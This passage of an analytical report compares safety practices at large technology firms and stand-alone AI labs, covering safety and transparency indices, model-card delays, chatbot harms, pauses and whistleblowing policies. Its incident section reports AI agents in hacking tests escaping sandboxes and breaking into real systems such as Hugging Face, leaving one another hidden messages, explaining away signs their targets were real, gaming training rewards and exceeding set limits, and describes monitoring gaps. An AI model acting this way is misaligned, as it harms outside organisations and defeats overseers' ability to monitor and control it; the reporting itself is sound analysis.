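Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in the AI Safety Index, by 2.01 to 1.32, but Meta is ahead by a point in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their study's narrow scope. The study excludes model cards and published research, where Google DeepMind is stronger and which the index counts. Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, such as a model automating an entire attack on a well-defended corporate network, and makes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

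This explains most of the reversal, but not why the index's reviewers also preferred Google DeepMind on frameworks alone, giving it a C and Meta a C-. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for that domain from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but its own panel did the grading. Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, so the two sets of graders were partly reading different texts. They may also have judged similar texts differently. A one-point lead on SaferAI's scale means little, because the middle of that scale moves in steps of 25 points for each criterion.

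The two ratings are also not fully independent, because they share indicators. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had worked separately.

### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their most important models. Disclosure is different from safety, because a company could describe careless work in full, but outsiders need disclosure to check almost anything else.

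The index consists of 100 pieces of information, each worth one point. Some directly concern safety, such as which outsiders tested a model before release, but others don't, such as how much water the company used in training. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time.

IBM, a large, long-established firm, scored 95, the highest result in the index's three editions. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, came next. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

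A large company can evidently be open. Openness may be easier for IBM than for Google, because IBM's models are not among the most capable and it has fewer secrets to keep from rivals. Selling mainly to businesses may also help. Wan and colleagues found that companies that do so disclosed far more than those selling to the public or to both. These companies include two large firms, IBM and Amazon, and two small ones, AI21 Labs and Writer. Amazon's middling score suggests that having business customers is not enough to make a company open.

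Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, leading developers that all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one. Differences between types of firm are clearer in the specific items they disclosed. Amazon and Google disclosed similar items to each other, as did Anthropic and OpenAI.

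The researchers did not score Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Adobe or Baidu, which declined to take part. They did score Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, which also submitted no report, because they thought these companies too important to omit. If the unscored large firms are more secretive than IBM and Google, the index makes large companies as a group look more open than they are.

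### The scores by type of firm

None of these researchers compare large technology firms with stand-alone labs. The averages below are new calculations from their published scores, with every company weighted equally. They include the earlier summer 2025 and winter 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* to check whether the result is stable.

| Rating | Large firms | Stand-alone labs and others |
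|---|---|---|
| Safety index, summer 2025 | 1.41 (2 firms) | 1.39 (5 firms) |
| Safety index, winter 2025 | 1.39 (3 firms) | 1.66 (5 firms) |
| Safety index, summer 2026 | 1.40 (3 firms) | 1.21 (6 firms) |
| The same, with xAI as a large firm | 1.21 (4 firms) | 1.32 (5 firms) |
| SaferAI's framework study | 17% (6 firms) | 21% (6 firms) |
| Transparency index | About 46 (5 firms) | About 37 (8 firms) |

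In the Summer 2026 index, whether smaller labs score higher than large firms depends on how xAI is classified. Large firms lead if xAI counts as a stand-alone lab and trail if it counts as part of SpaceX. Either choice is defensible, because xAI began as a start-up but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* now lists it as "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)".

Mistral has a similar effect. The institute first graded it in 2026. Without it, the stand-alone labs would average 1.39, almost the same as the large firms, even with xAI included.

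Scores for individual companies also fluctuate between editions. DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02 between the two 2025 editions, then fell to 0.47 in 2026. The company is unlikely to have become much more careful and then much less so within a year, so some of the change must come from the evidence available or how the reviewers judged it. The gap of 0.19 between the two groups is too small compared with these swings to support a conclusion.

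In SaferAI's study, the smaller companies score higher on average only because of Anthropic and OpenAI. The other four average about 15%, slightly below the large firms' 17%. If Anthropic and OpenAI are included but G42 is counted as a large firm, the smaller companies' lead narrows to about 20% against 18%.

A bigger problem with that comparison is that it leaves out companies with no framework to grade. Stelling and colleagues name five start-ups that had promised a framework but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They also mention Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither promised nor published one. If all seven counted as zero, the large firms would average about 15% and the others 10.5%, reversing the order. A zero is harsh on a company that manages risk without a formal policy, but it is a better guess than assuming that the missing companies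 resemble Anthropic.

The transparency result rests on IBM. Without it, the remaining large firms average about 34, slightly less than the smaller companies' 37.

Across the two safety ratings, the spread within each group is more consistent than the gap between the groups. In both, stand-alone labs take the top two places and the bottom one, with the large firms in between. In the framework study, the large firms score from 10% to 21% and the others from 8% to 34%. One possible reason is that a lab with few other businesses can follow its founders' convictions about safety, whether strong or weak. A large firm's lawyers and policy staff may prevent the worst results but also weaken the best ones. With so few companies, the pattern could easily be due to chance, but this explanation fits the ratings better than a general rule that either type of company takes more care.

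### Paperwork and practice

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 also have the five highest scores. Taking part is itself an indicator, but it is only one of ten in a single domain, so it can't directly explain much of the difference. The answers matter more as evidence. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, used the survey to share details of whistleblowing arrangements that they had not fully published. The cause may also run the other way, because a company with good practices has more reason to reply.

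Z.ai's result suggests that answering the survey does little by itself to raise a company's score. Z.ai answered it and scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

The transparency index shows more clearly how much effort can raise a score. Wan and colleagues sent every company its provisional score and invited corrections. Scores then rose by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of the increase came from new disclosure, which the researchers wanted to encourage, but some came from better paperwork. Four of the five large firms wrote their own reports for the index, compared with three of the eight other companies. Large firms can more easily spare staff for this work, which may partly explain their higher average.

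Ratings based on documents can be too low or too high. In SaferAI's study, a lab whose researchers routinely delay unsafe models would score badly if it had never written down a policy, while a company with a well-written policy would score well even if nobody followed it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their criteria assess whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment would work. A company could set its threshold for a dangerous capability far too high and still earn credit for having one.

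The AI Safety Index relies less on promises, since its reviewers also consider test results and known incidents. But the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also acknowledges that focusing on publicly documented practices may undervalue safety culture. In Schein's terms, the raters mostly see espoused values and a few artifacts, and have to guess at the underlying assumptions.

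The record occasionally includes both a company's promise and what it did afterwards. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing its safety test results, and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

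## How have large and small firms acted when safety was costly?

xAI prioritised launching Grok 4 early over a safety measure it had promised. Choices like this are better evidence of culture than a written policy, because keeping the promise would have meant launching later. They are hard to compare, since companies don't face identical choices at the same time. The closest matches since 2025 involve late model cards, chatbots that harmed users, AI agents that got into other organisations' computer systems, and decisions to stop work. At least one large firm and one stand-alone lab faced each of these.

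### Late model cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Ten months earlier, at the Seoul summit, it had promised to be open about how it assessed severe risks. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the launch, and outside experts complained that it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied.

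xAI, which was still a stand-alone lab, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. OpenAI had a milder case of its own. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card at all, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Anyone could see on the day of release that the document was missing, so nobody had to leak this. Google and OpenAI each decided for itself that its model belonged to an exempt category. Google's reason is weaker, because within days it had opened the "experimental" model to everyone who used its Gemini app. A fault could have reached a very large number of people. OpenAI's reason would be sound if GPT-4.1 had no capabilities beyond those of OpenAI's documented models.

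Without a model card, outsiders had to trust the company during the weeks when the model was new, which is when a warning would have been most useful. A missing card doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests. Google's delay was half as long as xAI's, but one pair of releases is too little evidence to say that large firms are more punctual.

### Chatbots that harmed users

On 14 August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted romantic or sensual conversation with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages an error and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

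In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. Other families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI that November.

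These are allegations, but OpenAI has admitted to a related misjudgement. In late April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because other tests and trials with users looked good.

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026, and blocked such edits of real people only several days later. Sexual material was already part of xAI's product,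 which had offered a "spicy" mode since the previous summer.

Meta's case is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that a large firm's layers of review protect users, because several departments read the rule and approved it. But xAI had fewer layers and did no better. It first responded to the many abusive images by limiting the tool to subscribers. All three companies tightened their rules after reporters, lawyers or regulators made the problem public.

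### Agents that entered outside systems

By 2026 developers were using models as agents, which complete long tasks without supervision. To find out whether agents could help criminals, developers gave them hacking exercises inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that agents should not be able to leave. They usually ran these exercises without the safeguards that the public versions have. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, agents got into real systems during tests or other research. All dates in the table are in 2026, and a dash marks a missing date.

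| Developer and case | Event | Developer found out | Became public | First disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: an unnamed institution's website | — | — | Early August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: a German-language wiki and other sites | — | — | About the start of September | Reuters |
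| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: an earlier break-in | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: unauthorised actions in a British government test | — | — | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| Meta: an unnamed outside service | — | When its testing contractor told it | 5 August | The Information; Meta confirmed it the same day |
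| Google | — | — | — | Google has acknowledged a case |

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. OpenAI had received several warnings. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff closed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service, but the people leading that response did not know about the messages. The tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

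OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

Critics of large corporations expect this kind of failure, in which one team sees a problem but the people with authority to act never learn of it. Of Westrum's types of organisation, it best fits the bureaucratic one, which neglects its messengers. It happened at a stand-alone lab, though one that had grown big enough for its teams to lose track of each other's work.

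Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and quickly announced this, the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warning in May, which it may not yet have connected to the attack.

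OpenAI's later account was much franker, but outsiders checked only part of it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, for an independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the roughly six weeks in which staff might have prevented it.

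OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which is how it found its first three cases. It began the search on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three cases by 24 July. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

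These cases happened because Irregular, a contractor that builds such tests, had left the environments connected to the internet through a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no connection. In July, Anthropic therefore argued that the cases were closer to an operational failure than to bad behaviour by its models, and compared them favourably with OpenAI's.

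Anthropic withdrew that claim in September. After more thorough experiments, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. In one experiment, researchers restarted its Mythos 5 model from points in the original exercise and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model claimed to believe. Few companies publicly correct a favorable account of themselves, and Anthropic did so within six weeks. The correction is also a reason to treat any developer's first report of an incident as provisional.

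Meta's case involved the same contractor, Irregular. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that a configuration error by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model access to the internet, and that the model then broke into an outside service. Meta learned of this from Irregular. It confirmed the case the day The Information, a technology news site, reported it, and it promised a full retrospective. Google also traced its case to a test environment that someone had left connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

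### Pauses and shelved releases

After the break-ins, both of the largest stand-alone labs stopped some of their work. OpenAI's first halt mainly affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in this training for the latest models it intended to release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

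In addition to the pause, OpenAI has taken on a continuing expense. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. A developer that spends $100 million on computing for such work would therefore pay about $20 million more to monitor it.

Even after the August overhaul, another of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these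 weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet undetected by its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

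In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. This is stronger evidence of restraint than either pause, because the company may lose the income from the release altogether rather than just receive it later.

Anthropic's halts were narrower but started earlier. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring and paused most new features.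 After the July discoveries it suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and had not resumed some of them by the end of August.

These steps show that a lab can slow down before an accident embarrasses it. But Anthropic gave this account on 31 August, after its own break-ins had become news, and much of it rests only on the company's word. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) treats the pauses as a new disclosure. Anthropic also admits that its spring effort overlooked the tests run by outside contractors, where all four of its break-ins began. Some human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

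Among the large firms, Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited the delay in mid-September when he implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. Anthropic disagrees and wants a lawful and verifiable way for developers to slow down together. Zuckerberg's opinion is weak evidence about how careful Meta is, because a company can oppose a general slowdown and still hold back a model that worries it. The delay is better evidence, though he cited it to argue that companies could be left to judge for themselves.

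These cases neither confirm nor refute the expectation that large firms can afford delays more easily because they have income from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for long and expensive halts, but they are by far the richest of the stand-alone labs, so their halts are weak evidence of what Mistral or Cohere would do with a few months of cash left. The comparison also includes only one large firm, Meta.

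### Why incident counts cannot rank the firms

Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins of its own and Meta has confirmed one, but these counts don't reliably measure how careless each company is.

Incident counts are also unreliable because incidents vary in scale. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, each with a single copy of the model working alone. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would count as one incident, the same as Meta's single break-in, although about 700 agents took part in it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

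Companies also differ in how often they do things that could go wrong. A developer that runs thousands of hacking exercises with its safeguards off will have more accidents than one that runs a few, and it may be running them because it takes the danger seriously. For chatbots, the number of users matters. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation in a given week that shows explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users. A lab with a million weekly users and the same rate would have 1,500, and might never face a lawsuit even if its chatbot handled these conversations worse.

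The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Suppose one developer's agents break into outside systems in 10 of a million test runs, and the developer checks every run. A second developer's agents do so in 10 of 100,000 runs, and it checks a tenth of the runs. The first developer will find about 10 break-ins and the second about one, even though the second's agents break in ten times as often.

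The number of cases Anthropic reported depended on how thoroughly it searched. By July it had found three, but its first review had missed some of the relevant records. Staff found the fourth in August only because they were gathering material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Developers largely choose what to reveal. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it. It has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) describes intrusions in India that none of the victims had detected and that were all reported by AI companies. India's cybersecurity agency did not name the companies. If a developer had kept quiet about a similar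 break-in, the incident would probably be missing from its public record.

Irregular's error allows a fairer comparison of how companies respond to the same fault. Griffin and Metz report that the problem behind Anthropic's cases also affected Meta and, according to a person familiar with the matter, OpenAI. Two stand-alone labs and a large firm had therefore all trusted the same contractor's environment. Because the error was Irregular's, each company's response is better evidence of its habits than the break-ins are.

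Anthropic found its own cases and published them before any reporter did. It described the first three at length but has said much less about the fourth. It has since given METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm, before each test, that the environment is sealed. OpenAI also disclosed its own case. Meta heard about its case from the contractor and confirmed it once the press had the story. According to Tom's Guide, Meta has not named the affected company or explained what its model changed there.

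On this one fault, the stand-alone labs were more open than the large firm. This reflects candour after an accident more than care beforehand, and it doesn't hold for all of OpenAI's conduct, as the wiki shows. Disclosure was also less damaging for whoever came second, because OpenAI had already taken the worst of the publicity over Hugging Face. Even Anthropic searched its records only after a rival's accident, by which time its January break-in had gone unnoticed for about six months.

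## What do employees say about safety work inside these firms?

Employees can see what outsiders have to infer, such as who asked for another week of testing, who refused, and what happened to the person who asked. Researchers have interviewed people in the industry about such things since at least 2019. They have mostly asked about responsible AI work, which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety, and have seldom studied frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For those labs, there is better evidence on the narrower question of what an employee risks by objecting.

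### What 161 studies found

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Most of the papers (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys, and only two used controlled experiments.

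More than 120 of the papers report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than developing and releasing AI systems. Interviewees describe understaffed teams, deadlines that leave no time for serious testing, and resistance from senior managers when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch. Some things have improved. In papers from before 2023, bias testing often depended on one employee who cared enough to do it. Later papers more often describe set procedures and staff hired to follow them.

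Deng and colleagues also conclude that start-ups struggle more than large technology companies to secure organisational support for this work, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a team for it. This finding bears most directly on firm size, but it rests on less evidence than the others. It relies on six papers, all published between 2020 and 2022.

The figure of 120 papers shows how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies deserve it. People who do responsible AI work are the most likely to agree to an interview about it, and specialists in most departments would like a bigger budget. But people in different jobs and countries have made the same complaint for six years, usually with details.

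Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. The reviewers' main finding is unfavorable to large employers, though their comparison of these employers with start-ups is favorable. All nine had published papers that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own work. They stopped searching in August 2025, before the break-ins and pauses of 2026. Most of the studies they found deal with older predictive systems rather than generative AI.

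### Large companies and start-ups

Individual studies show in more detail how safety work loses out, though most rely on interviews from before generative AI came to dominate the industry. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mainly major companies, in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and more than half worked alone. Some could not work out how to mention this work in their performance reviews.

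Employees interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said their companies mostly acted when somebody outside forced them to. One tactic was to ask in a meeting what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. When one interviewee raised questions of fairness, the response was "Whose job is this?" In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. These accounts support the suspicion that each department in a large firm may assume another has checked. The researchers found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, so the sample may over-represent one circle of frustrated people.

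Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. Most worked at start-ups, and the rest at places such as listed companies and a city government. The smallest employers had fewer than 15 staff. Individuals there generally had more power to make decisions than those in large technology companies, but they had less money and less developed ways of checking for bias.

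A lack of money can limit safety work. If developers train the same model several times on the same data, each version will have different defects, so a rich company can train several and release the best. Only the most technology-focused company in the study did this. A pet-care start-up, whose data was largely dog videos, could not afford to, so even if its engineers had the authority to reject a faulty model, they had no other version to compare it with.

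Start-ups also face pressure from investors and customers. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Many of the entrepreneurs valued scientific rigour, but the investors and customers they depended on either couldn't recognise it or cared more about growth. So the entrepreneurs marketed their products as "AI", a term that many of them thought had no precise meaning, while trying to keep their methods sound in private. They were describing their own companies and may have overstated how sound their methods were.

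Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had persuaded companies to take responsible AI work seriously. They interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023. Half of the interviewees worked for companies with more than 50,000 employees, and a quarter for companies with 10 to 100. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and nearly all mentioned the law. Other reasons included customers' demands, a wish to stand out from competitors, and a senior person who personally cared about the issue.

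Fear of the press can also make a company secretive. One interviewee's employer was doing responsible AI work but would not talk about it publicly, in case journalists attacked it for doing too little.

Wang and colleagues heard conflicting views on company size. Two interviewees, both at very large companies, said that larger, established companies had more room for this work. An interviewee at a small firm that makes hiring software thought that a start-up had more freedom when it was not trying to raise money. Several others said that the work expanded in good years and shrank in bad ones. Rose similarly found that safety followed profits at small airlines. These are only a handful of remarks, but they suggest asking about a company's finances at the time as well as its number of staff.

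Together, the studies suggest that large companies can pay for safety work but make it hard for staff to get a decision, whereas small companies can decide quickly but cannot pay for the work. The studies don't measure this difference, because Rakova and colleagues studied mainly large companies and Hopkins and Booth studied mainly small ones, using different questions and recruitment methods.

### Why frontier labs may differ

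The start-ups in these studies mostly build applications, such as tools for exercise, selling property or learning languages, and many had only a few million dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most expensive models and can afford to test them. The finding about scarce resources may fit a lab like Mistral or Cohere somewhat better, but even those labs have much more money than a pet-care company with a dozen staff.

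Customers may notice a biased hiring tool and complain, which gives staff an argument for fixing it. Employees who test for catastrophic risks get less help from customers and have to rely on the company's convictions, its regulators or the fear of a disaster that has not yet happened. But several frontier labs hire people specifically to study catastrophic risk, and their founders talk about it in public, so safety staff there might have higher status than the volunteers of 2019.

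Few studies cover employees inside these firms. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and say it is unclear whether the older findings apply to the development of generative AI. Some of those findings probably do apply. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security staff did not know what their colleagues had already noticed. This is much like the uncertain responsibilities that Rakova and colleagues had heard about, but one incident can't show how often this happens.

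### Policies for raising concerns

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe needs someone to report it to and some assurance of keeping their job afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies' written whistleblowing policies in November 2025, giving items up to 10 points. The table shows the overall average and the scores for three of the items.

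| Developer | Group at the time | Overall | Range of people protected | Ease of finding the policy | Information on reporting outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Large firm | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Stand-alone lab | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Stand-alone lab | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | Large firm | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | Stand-alone lab | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
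| Alibaba | Large firm | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Stand-alone lab | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | Stand-alone lab | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three large firms average about 2.5 and the five stand-alone labs 2.1. That gap is trivial given how widely scores vary within each group. The leaders scored well for different reasons. OpenAI's policy was easy to find but protected fewer kinds of people, while Anthropic's was not public but protected a wide range, including contractors and former staff.

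OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version that covers AI safety concerns as well as breaches of the law or company rules. *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces the institute's survey, in which Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic planned to share more, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that it was about to publish its policy. Google DeepMind's staff were covered by Alphabet's code of conduct, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (July 2025). A group-wide code may give them an experienced compliance department, but its staff may know more about fraud or harassment than about disputed model tests.

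A policy also reveals little about what happens to the people who use it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists six developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, and finds that none publishes the outcomes of its system. Useful figures would include how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, and how many of the employees who raised them were still at the company a year later.

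Internal channels matter because most people try them first. The group's appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received SEC awards had first raised the matter internally. The data cover only successful reports, mostly from people in finance, so the share in AI could be different.

### Agreements not to criticise

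Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused, or who signed and later criticised the company, risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. *Call on AI Companies* points out that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after this row.

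Like OpenAI, Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, one of its founders said the company would stop doing so and would not enforce the existing clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation had kept them from raising legitimate concerns.

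The letter's signatories mainly argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Companies had a reasonable objection to the last request, because an employee who is wrong about a danger could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses for no benefit. Anonymous reporting partly answers this objection, since staff with a good alternative have less reason to call a journalist.

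Where the signatories worked doesn't show which company frightened its staff most. Former OpenAI employees had just been through a public fight over their contracts and knew one another, which made it easier to organise a letter. Nobody from Meta, Microsoft or Amazon signed, but employees there may have been content, more afraid, or never asked.

Meta went further than OpenAI by enforcing its non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, published a critical memoir in 2025, and Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) cites a Guardian report that she faced bankruptcy after the ban. Meta says the book contains false accusations. She left in 2017 and was not an AI safety researcher, so the case is only indirect evidence of how Meta treats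 warnings about its models, though current staff can still draw conclusions from it. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

### What the law now protects

California has since met part of the letter's main demand. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. They can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports.

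The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law defines a catastrophe as something like 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. An engineer on another team, or someone worried about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a lab with billions in funding and little revenue may be exempt.

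METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists whistleblower protections as a topic in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. METR (2026) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. In the US, senators from both parties proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would provide national protection.

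### What a proper survey would need

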